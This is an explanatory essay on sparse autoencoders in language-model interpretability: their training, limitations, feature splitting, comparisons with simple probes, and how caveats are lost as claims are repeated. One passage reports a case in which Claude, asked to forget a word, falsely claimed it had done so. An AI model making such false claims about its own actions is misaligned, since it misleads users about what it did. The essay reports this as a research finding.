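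All four texts are about one method, which makes it easier to see how format affected their caveats. They also share some authors. Lee Sharkey worked on the post and the conference paper, and Hoagy Cunningham worked on the conference paper and the 2024 report. However, the later authors had more results to draw on, so any differences in the caveats may not be due to format alone.

### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

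Researchers run a language model over a large amount of text and save the activations from one layer. For each saved list of activations x, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, calculates a strength for every candidate feature:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

W and b are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most features can be completely off. The second half, the decoder, uses these strengths to rebuild x as the weighted sum x̂ = h₁d₁ + … + hₘdₘ. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

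loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + … + hₘ).

If λ, the weight of the penalty on active features, is too low, too many features are active at once, and if it is too high, the SAE reconstructs the activations badly. An SAE could also halve the penalty on a feature without changing the reconstruction, by halving the feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction. To prevent this, researchers fix the length of every direction at 1 or, in the penalty, multiply each feature's strength by the length of its direction.

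The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, a problem called shrinkage. Suppose λ is 1 and a single feature should have a strength of 2. If h is the SAE's estimate, the loss is (2 − h)² + h, which is lowest when h is 1.5. The underestimate in this simple case is λ/2. Sharkey pointed this out in a later review of the Conjecture post, and Templeton and colleagues thought shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

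The loss also takes no account of whether people can understand the features, so researchers have to test that afterwards.

### How the method spread

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, first tried the method on artificial data. They chose random directions as the true features, twice as many as the data had dimensions, and made each data point by adding a few of them together. They matched each true feature with the most similar direction the SAE had learned, and averaged the similarities. The SAE recovered almost all the true features, even when it had room for up to eight times as many.

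The results from a small language model were much less clear. Nobody knew the model's true features, so the researchers compared dictionaries of different sizes (a dictionary is the set of features an SAE learns). If all the SAEs were finding the true features, the features in a small dictionary should have close matches in a larger one, but they were often quite different.

The researchers listed seven possible reasons. One was that their SAEs were too small, which more computing power could fix. Another was that the language model had no consistent set of features to find, which would be a much deeper problem. They called their results "preliminary and incomplete" and said they were publishing early so that others could start using the method.

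*Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, by other researchers, reproduced the results of Conjecture's original post on artificial data. It included public code and mentions two other replications, one of them at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues say the original post motivated their work. Bricken and colleagues credit it with focusing on SAEs when Anthropic was still treating them as one of several options.

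Sharkey later estimated that the post had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. He also admitted that the team had scaled the sparsity penalty incorrectly, which had made it harder to find good settings. Someone noticed the error while working on the conference paper.

### Different dictionaries, different features

The mismatch between dictionaries was an early sign of a lasting problem. Cunningham and colleagues found another when they varied the sparsity penalty and saw a smooth trade-off between the number of features used and the quality of the reconstruction. If there were one correct way to divide up the activations, using more features might suddenly stop improving the reconstruction at some point. They called the smooth trade-off "some evidence" against a single correct division, but said they would need many more experiments to confirm it.

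This caveat is in an appendix. In the abstract, they wrote that it is "possible to resolve superposition in language models" with their method, and their limitations section does not mention the caveat. ICLR published the paper the following year with the authors in a different order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

Bricken and colleagues discussed the problem much more openly. Their dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. They called this feature splitting. Of the three base64 features, one responded mostly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

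"Towards Monosemanticity" suggested that the model might have an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize, so choosing the right dictionary size would matter less. But it also said that the idea of a correct number of features might not make sense.

To test whether the features were reproducible, they also trained the same small language model twice from different random starting points. They matched each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Features therefore recurred more reliably than neurons, but many had no close match. The researchers thought the SAEs might have split features differently, or the two models might have learned different ones.

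A feature for San Francisco in the smallest sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet split into two features in the next size up and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues warned that messy splitting could mislead researchers, for example through the way it grouped concepts related to dishonesty, but said they had seen no evidence of this.

Sharkey was more direct in his forum review. He wrote that SAEs probably don't learn the features that matter most to how a network functions, and that the features they do learn are probably too fine-grained.

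### Lost information, missing features and cost

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so researchers can test how much it leaves out by putting it back into the language model. When Cunningham and colleagues did this in one layer of a small model, perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely tokens and choosing among 40. They reported the result in their limitations section, and it is one of the most specific caveats in the four texts.

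In a similar test, Bricken and colleagues found that their main SAE recovered 79% of the layer's benefit and a much larger one recovered 94.5%. They advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt", partly because explaining each further percentage point might require more and more features.

Percentages like these can make the damage look small because they compare it with the damage from deleting the whole layer. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Bushnaq instead estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs into a language model usually makes it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth as much computing power. His estimate extrapolates from general trends, but it gives a better idea of how much the SAE has missed.

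Templeton and colleagues showed that SAEs can also miss whole concepts. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million tokens. This left about 12 million working features. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

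Rarer concepts were more likely to be missing. The pattern suggested that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The researchers thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding everything.

In July 2024, Anthropic published two essays on these obstacles by Chris Olah, one of the report's authors, under its usual lab-meeting disclaimer. In "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", Olah noted that the SAE had found features for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covered individual coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighborhood contains at least a hundred such places, there could be at least a hundred times as many features still to find, and most might be too rare for researchers ever to observe.

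In the other essay, "The Next Five Hurdles", Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important problem in the field. He thought researchers had since made very significant progress on it, citing the conference paper and both Anthropic reports, and he looked ahead to five further obstacles. In May, Templeton and colleagues had already described several such obstacles, including features spread across layers or hidden in attention heads. Olah was optimistic because researchers could work on the obstacles in parallel. But some of the most damaging later results were about the work on superposition, which he thought was going well.

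The texts differ most on cost. Conjecture's researchers warned that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training those models, partly because they had very tentatively estimated that a small model had over 100,000 features. Cunningham and colleagues called SAEs "scalable" and emphasized that training one took far less computing power than training the original model. One of their SAEs trained in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

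The conference paper's claim about training an SAE and the forum post's warning about finding all of a model's features were both right in a way. Anthropic did train SAEs on a commercial model, but Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all its features with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

### The 2024 opening and the 2026 abstract

Templeton and colleagues began their 2024 web report by saying they were "pleased to report extracting high-quality features" from Claude 3 Sonnet. The opening also includes a caution, but it is about safety. They explained that finding a feature related to lying does not show that the model lies, and they called the research "very preliminary". They then listed six key results without mentioning a limitation. The long discussion of what the SAEs had missed and why they were hard to evaluate comes at the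 end of the report.

In May 2026, Templeton and colleagues released a version of their paper with an abstract. They end the abstract by stating that "significant limitations remain": their set of features is incomplete, and they have no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

The 2024 text already included both limitations, and the authors later moved them to the abstract, where more people would read them. The change may reflect two years of disappointing results, or just the habit of ending an abstract with a limitation. The original opening remains in the introduction, including the phrase "high-quality features".

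### Can researchers tell a good dictionary from a bad one?

The second limitation in the new abstract is more serious. Researchers need to know whether an SAE has found something real about the language model, and each of the four teams approached this differently.

Cunningham and colleagues used an automated score to measure how interpretable features were. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". Another uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. SAE features scored higher on average than the alternatives in early layers, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. Scores also varied widely among the "highly interpretable" features, with the first five in one dictionary ranging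 from −0.11 to 0.57.

Bricken and colleagues also had a person rate features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12. They considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The rater was one of the paper's authors and rated only 162 features and neurons. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent because they had no systematic way to recognize good features.

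They also considered that an SAE might be finding patterns in the text rather than anything the language model had learned. To check, they shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained another SAE on its activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the others responded to seemingly arbitrary text. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure.

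*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for trained and random models, across model sizes and layers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bricken and colleagues, who examined the features directly. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so an automated measure might give it a high score even if it reveals nothing about what the model has learned.

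In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found a similar weakness in these measures by randomizing parts of the SAE instead of the language model. Bricken and colleagues had seen that researchers needed better measures and had chosen a sensible check, but they did not foresee how poorly the usual measures would perform in similar checks by other researchers.

Another weakness is that researchers usually start from passages where a feature is active. This shows whether the concept is present in those passages, but not how often the concept appears when the feature is inactive. In July 2024, researchers at Anthropic had Claude search 160,000 short passages for each of four concepts from the 2024 report. They found too few examples of the Golden Gate Bridge to test its feature. The other three features did not match their descriptions perfectly, and several features together seemed to represent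 each broad topic. Someone who uses one feature as a detector could therefore miss many cases.

### Tests against simpler methods

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help people detect concepts. They used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had been on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. For each question, they trained a probe on the SAE features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then compared it with five standard kinds of probe trained directly on the activations.

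For each dataset, the researchers picked the probe that did best on validation data, then measured how well it did on new examples. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Counting only the datasets where the SAE probe won would have been misleading, because any method will sometimes win by luck.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected SAEs to be more useful when data was scarce, so they tested training sets with as few as two examples. They also tried unbalanced data and wrong labels. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions.

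SAEs had looked most promising when data was scarce. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the same few examples they used to find certain features. They could not interpret any of the probe directions, and in most cases could not use them to change the model's behavior as intended, even where changing the feature worked. They warned that it "remains to be seen" whether this would be a compelling advantage in practice, and acknowledged that they had not rigorously compared SAEs with other ways of steering a model. The new results justify their doubt about the practical advantage, but do not show that their comparison was wrong, since it covered a few cases and mostly concerned steering.

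SAE probes also often did worse when the test examples differed from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, for example by changing the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Earlier evidence had suggested that SAE features could generalize. The SAEs in the 2024 report were trained only on text, yet many of their features also responded to relevant images, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages. Templeton and colleagues considered the response to images a reason for optimism but called the observation very preliminary. Individual features can evidently generalize to new kinds of input even when probes built from SAE features do not.

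In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own negative results and announced that the team was giving SAE research lower priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both projects, so they are not entirely independent. Both tested whether something simpler worked better than SAEs, while most of the earlier caveats were about whether SAEs worked well enough.

### Successes and defenses

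Other researchers had already found uses for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one project in which SAE features helped remove bias from a classifier, and another that used them to find undesirable features in a model trained to predict people's preferences. In a third, removing SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code when there was little labelled data. Some of these projects compared SAEs with alternatives more rigorously than others. Because each examined a single case in detail, they show that SAEs can be useful but not how often.

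A stronger defense is that SAEs can find things nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, but an SAE produces millions of candidate features at once. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, it falsely claimed to have done so. They noticed that a feature for internal conflict, which they might not have thought to build a probe for, was active just before the reply. When they strengthened the feature, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget.

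They made the same argument about Othello-GPT, writing that using an SAE would have avoided researchers' initial, mistaken assumption that the network tracked pieces by color. But an SAE that avoids this mistake can still miss most of the features researchers want to find. SAEs found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT, according to the title of a forum post they cite elsewhere in the report.

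Nanda offered a similar defense in 2025, when he said that SAEs are better for suggesting explanations than for detecting known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues' results only partly support this view. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding mislabelled data and misleading patterns in a dataset, but the researchers got similar results with simple alternatives. They did not rule out other uses. Anthropic was still developing SAEs in June 2026, when it reported features for whole turns of conversation.

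### Which problems had earlier warnings

The authors anticipated most of the ways in which SAEs might give an incomplete or unstable description of a model. They were less prepared for the finding that simple probes often did the same job as well or better. None gave a probability that any problem would prove serious. Templeton and colleagues came closest to ranking their limitations, by separating "superficial" ones from "deeply fundamental challenges".

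| Problem | Did an earlier text flag it? | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries of different sizes contain different features | Yes, from 2022 | Forum post, conference paper (appendix) and both web reports |
| SAEs may not find the features the model uses | Yes | Forum post, author's forum review and both web reports |
| Reconstructions lose information the model needs | Yes, with figures | Conference paper (limitations section) and 2023 web report |
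| Many concepts have no feature | Yes, with figures | 2024 web report and July 2024 update |
| Finding every feature would cost too much | Yes, though the conference paper emphasized low cost | Forum post and both web reports |
| Strengths are too low (shrinkage) | Yes, but not in the original post | Author's forum review and 2024 web report |
| Quality scores barely distinguish trained from random | Partly; the authors wanted better measures, but their own check was reassuring | Both web reports |
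| SAE probes give no average gain over simple ones | Partly; the authors doubted whether SAEs had a practical advantage | 2024 web report |
| SAE probes often do worse on unfamiliar inputs | Only in general terms; early signs seemed encouraging | 2024 web report |

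## Do readers take notice of the caveats?

A caveat helps readers only if they remember it along with the claim. Conjecture's 2022 forum post on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) included a number that its authors hedged about as heavily as they could, but one of them later wished they had left the number out.

### The 100,000-feature estimate

Conjecture's researchers wanted to estimate how many features a small language model had. On artificial data with a known number of features, an SAE almost never had dead features unless its dictionary was larger than that number. They could therefore enlarge the dictionary until some features died and use that size as an estimate. In the language model, no features died even in the largest dictionary. If the same rule applied, the model had over 100,000 features, or about 390 for each of the 256 values passed between its layers.

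The researchers asked readers to take this result with "a very heavy pinch of salt", partly because noise in the data might have kept features alive. Their two other methods for finding the right dictionary size gave no clear answer. In the conclusion, they gave the number alongside caveats, calling the evidence "very weak, tentative" and saying they were "not at all confident" in the result.

Lee Sharkey still had the impression that many people read too much into the post. In his later review, he regretted giving a specific figure and thought the team could have avoided the misunderstanding by omitting it, or by not publishing the language-model results at all. Sharkey gave no examples, so it is hard to say how many people misread the post, or how badly.

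An explainer that another forum user wrote in June 2023 suggests how readers could miss part of a caveat. The user listed the result as 100,000 features and called the estimate rough but alarming. The word "rough" kept some of the doubt, but the user presented the researchers' lower bound as an estimate of the total.

By then the researchers had a new reason to distrust the figure. In April 2023 they wrote that they suspected their SAEs had been severely undertrained. They had also tried a much smaller model, with lists of 16 values, and very tentatively estimated that one layer had 512 to 1,024 features, or 32 to 64 per value. The two models are too different for this estimate to refute the first, but it shows how far such estimates can vary.

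Omitting the number would also have had a drawback, because it was the main support for the warning that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them. The researchers could instead have reported only their observation that no features died in a dictionary of a certain size. People who repeated that would have been describing an experimental result rather than making a claim about how many features the model had.

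### Klein's objection to confidence labels

Sharkey worried that readers had overlooked the caveats. The journalist Ezra Klein suggested that a caveat could make readers more convinced. In an interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Klein described Scott Alexander putting "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of aggressive argument, and said that many people do this. He wondered whether readers become more careful when they see it, or decide that such a self-critical author must be right.

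Klein thought numbers made the problem worse. The philosopher Toby Ord had published a table of his best guesses about the chances of various catastrophes, and Klein saw some value in the discipline this required. But he thought many readers find "1 in 30" more convincing than "a low but real chance", even when the author has no data. He also recalled that when the economist Larry Summers worked in government, he constantly asked colleagues what probability they put on their statements. Klein thought people who are asked this make up numbers.

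Wiblin replied that any large group includes some people who deserve this criticism and others who are almost the opposite, and Klein agreed. Wiblin had already raised a related risk for writers, that criticizing yourself can be so satisfying that you feel redeemed for your mistakes. Neither of them had evidence about how readers respond, and Klein presented his concern as a pitfall he had noticed.

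Readers can trust an author more without believing the claim more. If a 60% label makes readers trust the author, and they then think the claim is 60% likely, the label has worked. Klein worries that they will think it is 80% likely. Researchers could test this by giving people the same essay with no label, a 60% label or a 95% label, then asking how likely the claim is and, separately, how much they trust the author.

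An Effective Altruism Forum user who had heard the interview agreed that a bare percentage can mislead, and proposed that authors report how far their confidence has moved. An author who went from 50% to 60% and one who went from 90% to 60% would both write 60%. The first author's odds rose from 1:1 to 3:2, so they treated the new evidence as 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The second author's odds fell from 9:1 to 3:2, so they treated the evidence as six times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

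One commenter preferred that authors name the assumption most likely to undermine their argument and say how confident they are in it. Lin and Liu want something similar from interpretability papers. Both approaches give readers something to examine besides how honest the author seems.

### Zuegel's defense

Devon Zuegel's experience partly supports Klein. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, she reports that readers often praised her for the epistemic status notes on her posts. She found this hilarious because she had started using them as a "hack" to publish half-baked ideas.

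Her example is an essay about Singapore, in which she argued that totalitarian government might make sense at a very small scale. She had researched it well but could argue the opposite just as convincingly, so she left it in a folder for years. When she mentioned it to a friend, she noticed that she was comfortable discussing the idea aloud, where she could say how unsure she was. She realized she could say that in writing too.

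Readers therefore admired a habit she had started as a way around her own standards. They praised the notes, but that doesn't show they found her arguments more convincing.

Zuegel came to value the notes for other reasons. When authors explain how they reached a conclusion, readers can say which step they reject instead of disputing the whole argument. Readers who know how thoroughly an author has researched a subject are less likely to get angry about obvious gaps. Authors can also explore odd ideas without tying their identity to them, which makes it easier to admit a mistake later. She concedes that the notes are crude.

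None of these benefits requires a percentage, the feature that bothered Klein most. On this post, Zuegel wrote that she had high confidence in her account of her own experience and "mid-high" confidence that it applied to other people. She also said that she had dictated a draft and read it over once. Readers can use that information even if they don't know how good her judgement is.

### The policy memo

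Some people who act on a research claim never read the original work. In May 2024, on the day Anthropic released "Scaling Monosemanticity", Stephen Casper accused the company of overselling its research. He objected to broad statements in the report, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and to the many promotional posts that he said the company and its employees published with each new result. This publicity seemed to him to have led to a claim in a policy memo that researchers had solved the black-box problem, the difficulty of seeing how AI models reach their conclusions.

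The memo came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In arguing against advocates of AI safety guidelines, the firm told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that unspecified "recent advancements" had "resolved" the issue. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the passage.

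One commenter on Casper's post called the accusation unfair. They agreed that Anthropic was overstating how useful interpretability was, but said it had been clear that the field was far from solving the problem. They cited a passage in the report expressing doubt that the method captured what researchers care about, and Chris Olah's remark in the *New York Times* that many challenges lay ahead. Another commenter thought the firm had lied rather than been misled. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Neel Nanda said that nearly any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was not a reasonable misinterpretation.

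Casper accepted that these points were basically fair and that Olah and his colleagues had described the remaining work well. But he still expected claims like the one about "interpretable features" to contribute to the misconception. He thought it was at least somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, making their statements harder for opponents to misuse, though he acknowledged that this might take too much effort to be worthwhile.

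The dates weaken the evidence on both sides. The firm first made its claim in 2023, so nothing in the May 2024 report can have caused it, and the caveats in that report and in the *New York Times* can't have prevented it. A more likely source is "Towards Monosemanticity", from October 2023, but that report covered only a tiny language model. The connection with Anthropic is a guess, since the firm didn't say which advancements it meant.

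Later comments from the memo's supporters are more informative about readers. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the statement and that it was clearly incorrect, but that he didn't care much about the issue. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim to the US Senate and admitted when pressed that it was untrue. According to If Anyone Builds It, there was no known attempt to correct the record with either government. More careful wording by Anthropic would probably have made little difference to people who hadn't checked their own statement.

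The *New York Times* did pass on some caveats, and Casper himself said its article included helpful criticism of the work's limitations. But after mentioning future challenges, Olah said that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Someone repeating his remark could easily leave out the challenges.

### How hedges disappear when others repeat a claim

Scientists also often omit hedges when they paraphrase one another's claims, according to a 2001 study by Horn described in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (Chen, Song and Heo, 2017). The 2017 paper doesn't give a rate.

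Chen and colleagues also observe that a citation can act as a hedge, because it shifts responsibility to the original author. A writer who changes "X may cause Y" to "X causes Y" and adds a citation might therefore not feel they have exaggerated, but the next writer may see only the plain statement. If each writer had a 70% chance of keeping a hedge, to take an invented figure, it would remain after three retellings only about a third of the time.

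Limits on a claim can disappear in the same way. "The Discrete-Log Clock" repeated Nanda and his co-authors' claim about modular addition with the word "fully" but without the restriction to "these networks".

### Abstracts and AI summaries

Many people now ask an AI model about research instead of reading it. The model may have had access only to the abstract, because of paywalls or copyright. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether abstracts sound more confident than the rest of a paper. He gave whole articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. He used it to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions.

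The model gave all three ratings for 14,149 articles, about 42% of the sample. Many of the others lacked one of the sections. In six of the journals, covering subjects from electronics to healthcare, claims were weakest on average in the discussion. They were strongest in the abstract in some of these journals and in the conclusions in others, and most of the differences were statistically significant. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections received similar ratings.

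Thelwall concludes that AI models relying on abstracts may express too much certainty and pass it on to users. The experiment supports only part of this argument. Its results suggest that authors often put their doubts in the discussion, where a model with only the abstract would miss them. But the model always had the full article and wrote no summaries, so the results don't show how it would describe the findings to a user. The experiment also had no human readers. The model rated all three sections in one answer, so how abstracts usually sound may have influenced its scores.

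Joshi and colleagues found no such difference in interpretability papers, but their annotators ignored hedges. Authors could use equally strong verbs throughout a paper and still put most of their hedges, such as "may" and "might", in the discussion.

A person or AI model that read only the abstracts of the SAE papers would miss the doubts in Cunningham and colleagues' appendix, but would see the limitations in the abstract that Templeton and colleagues added in 2026.
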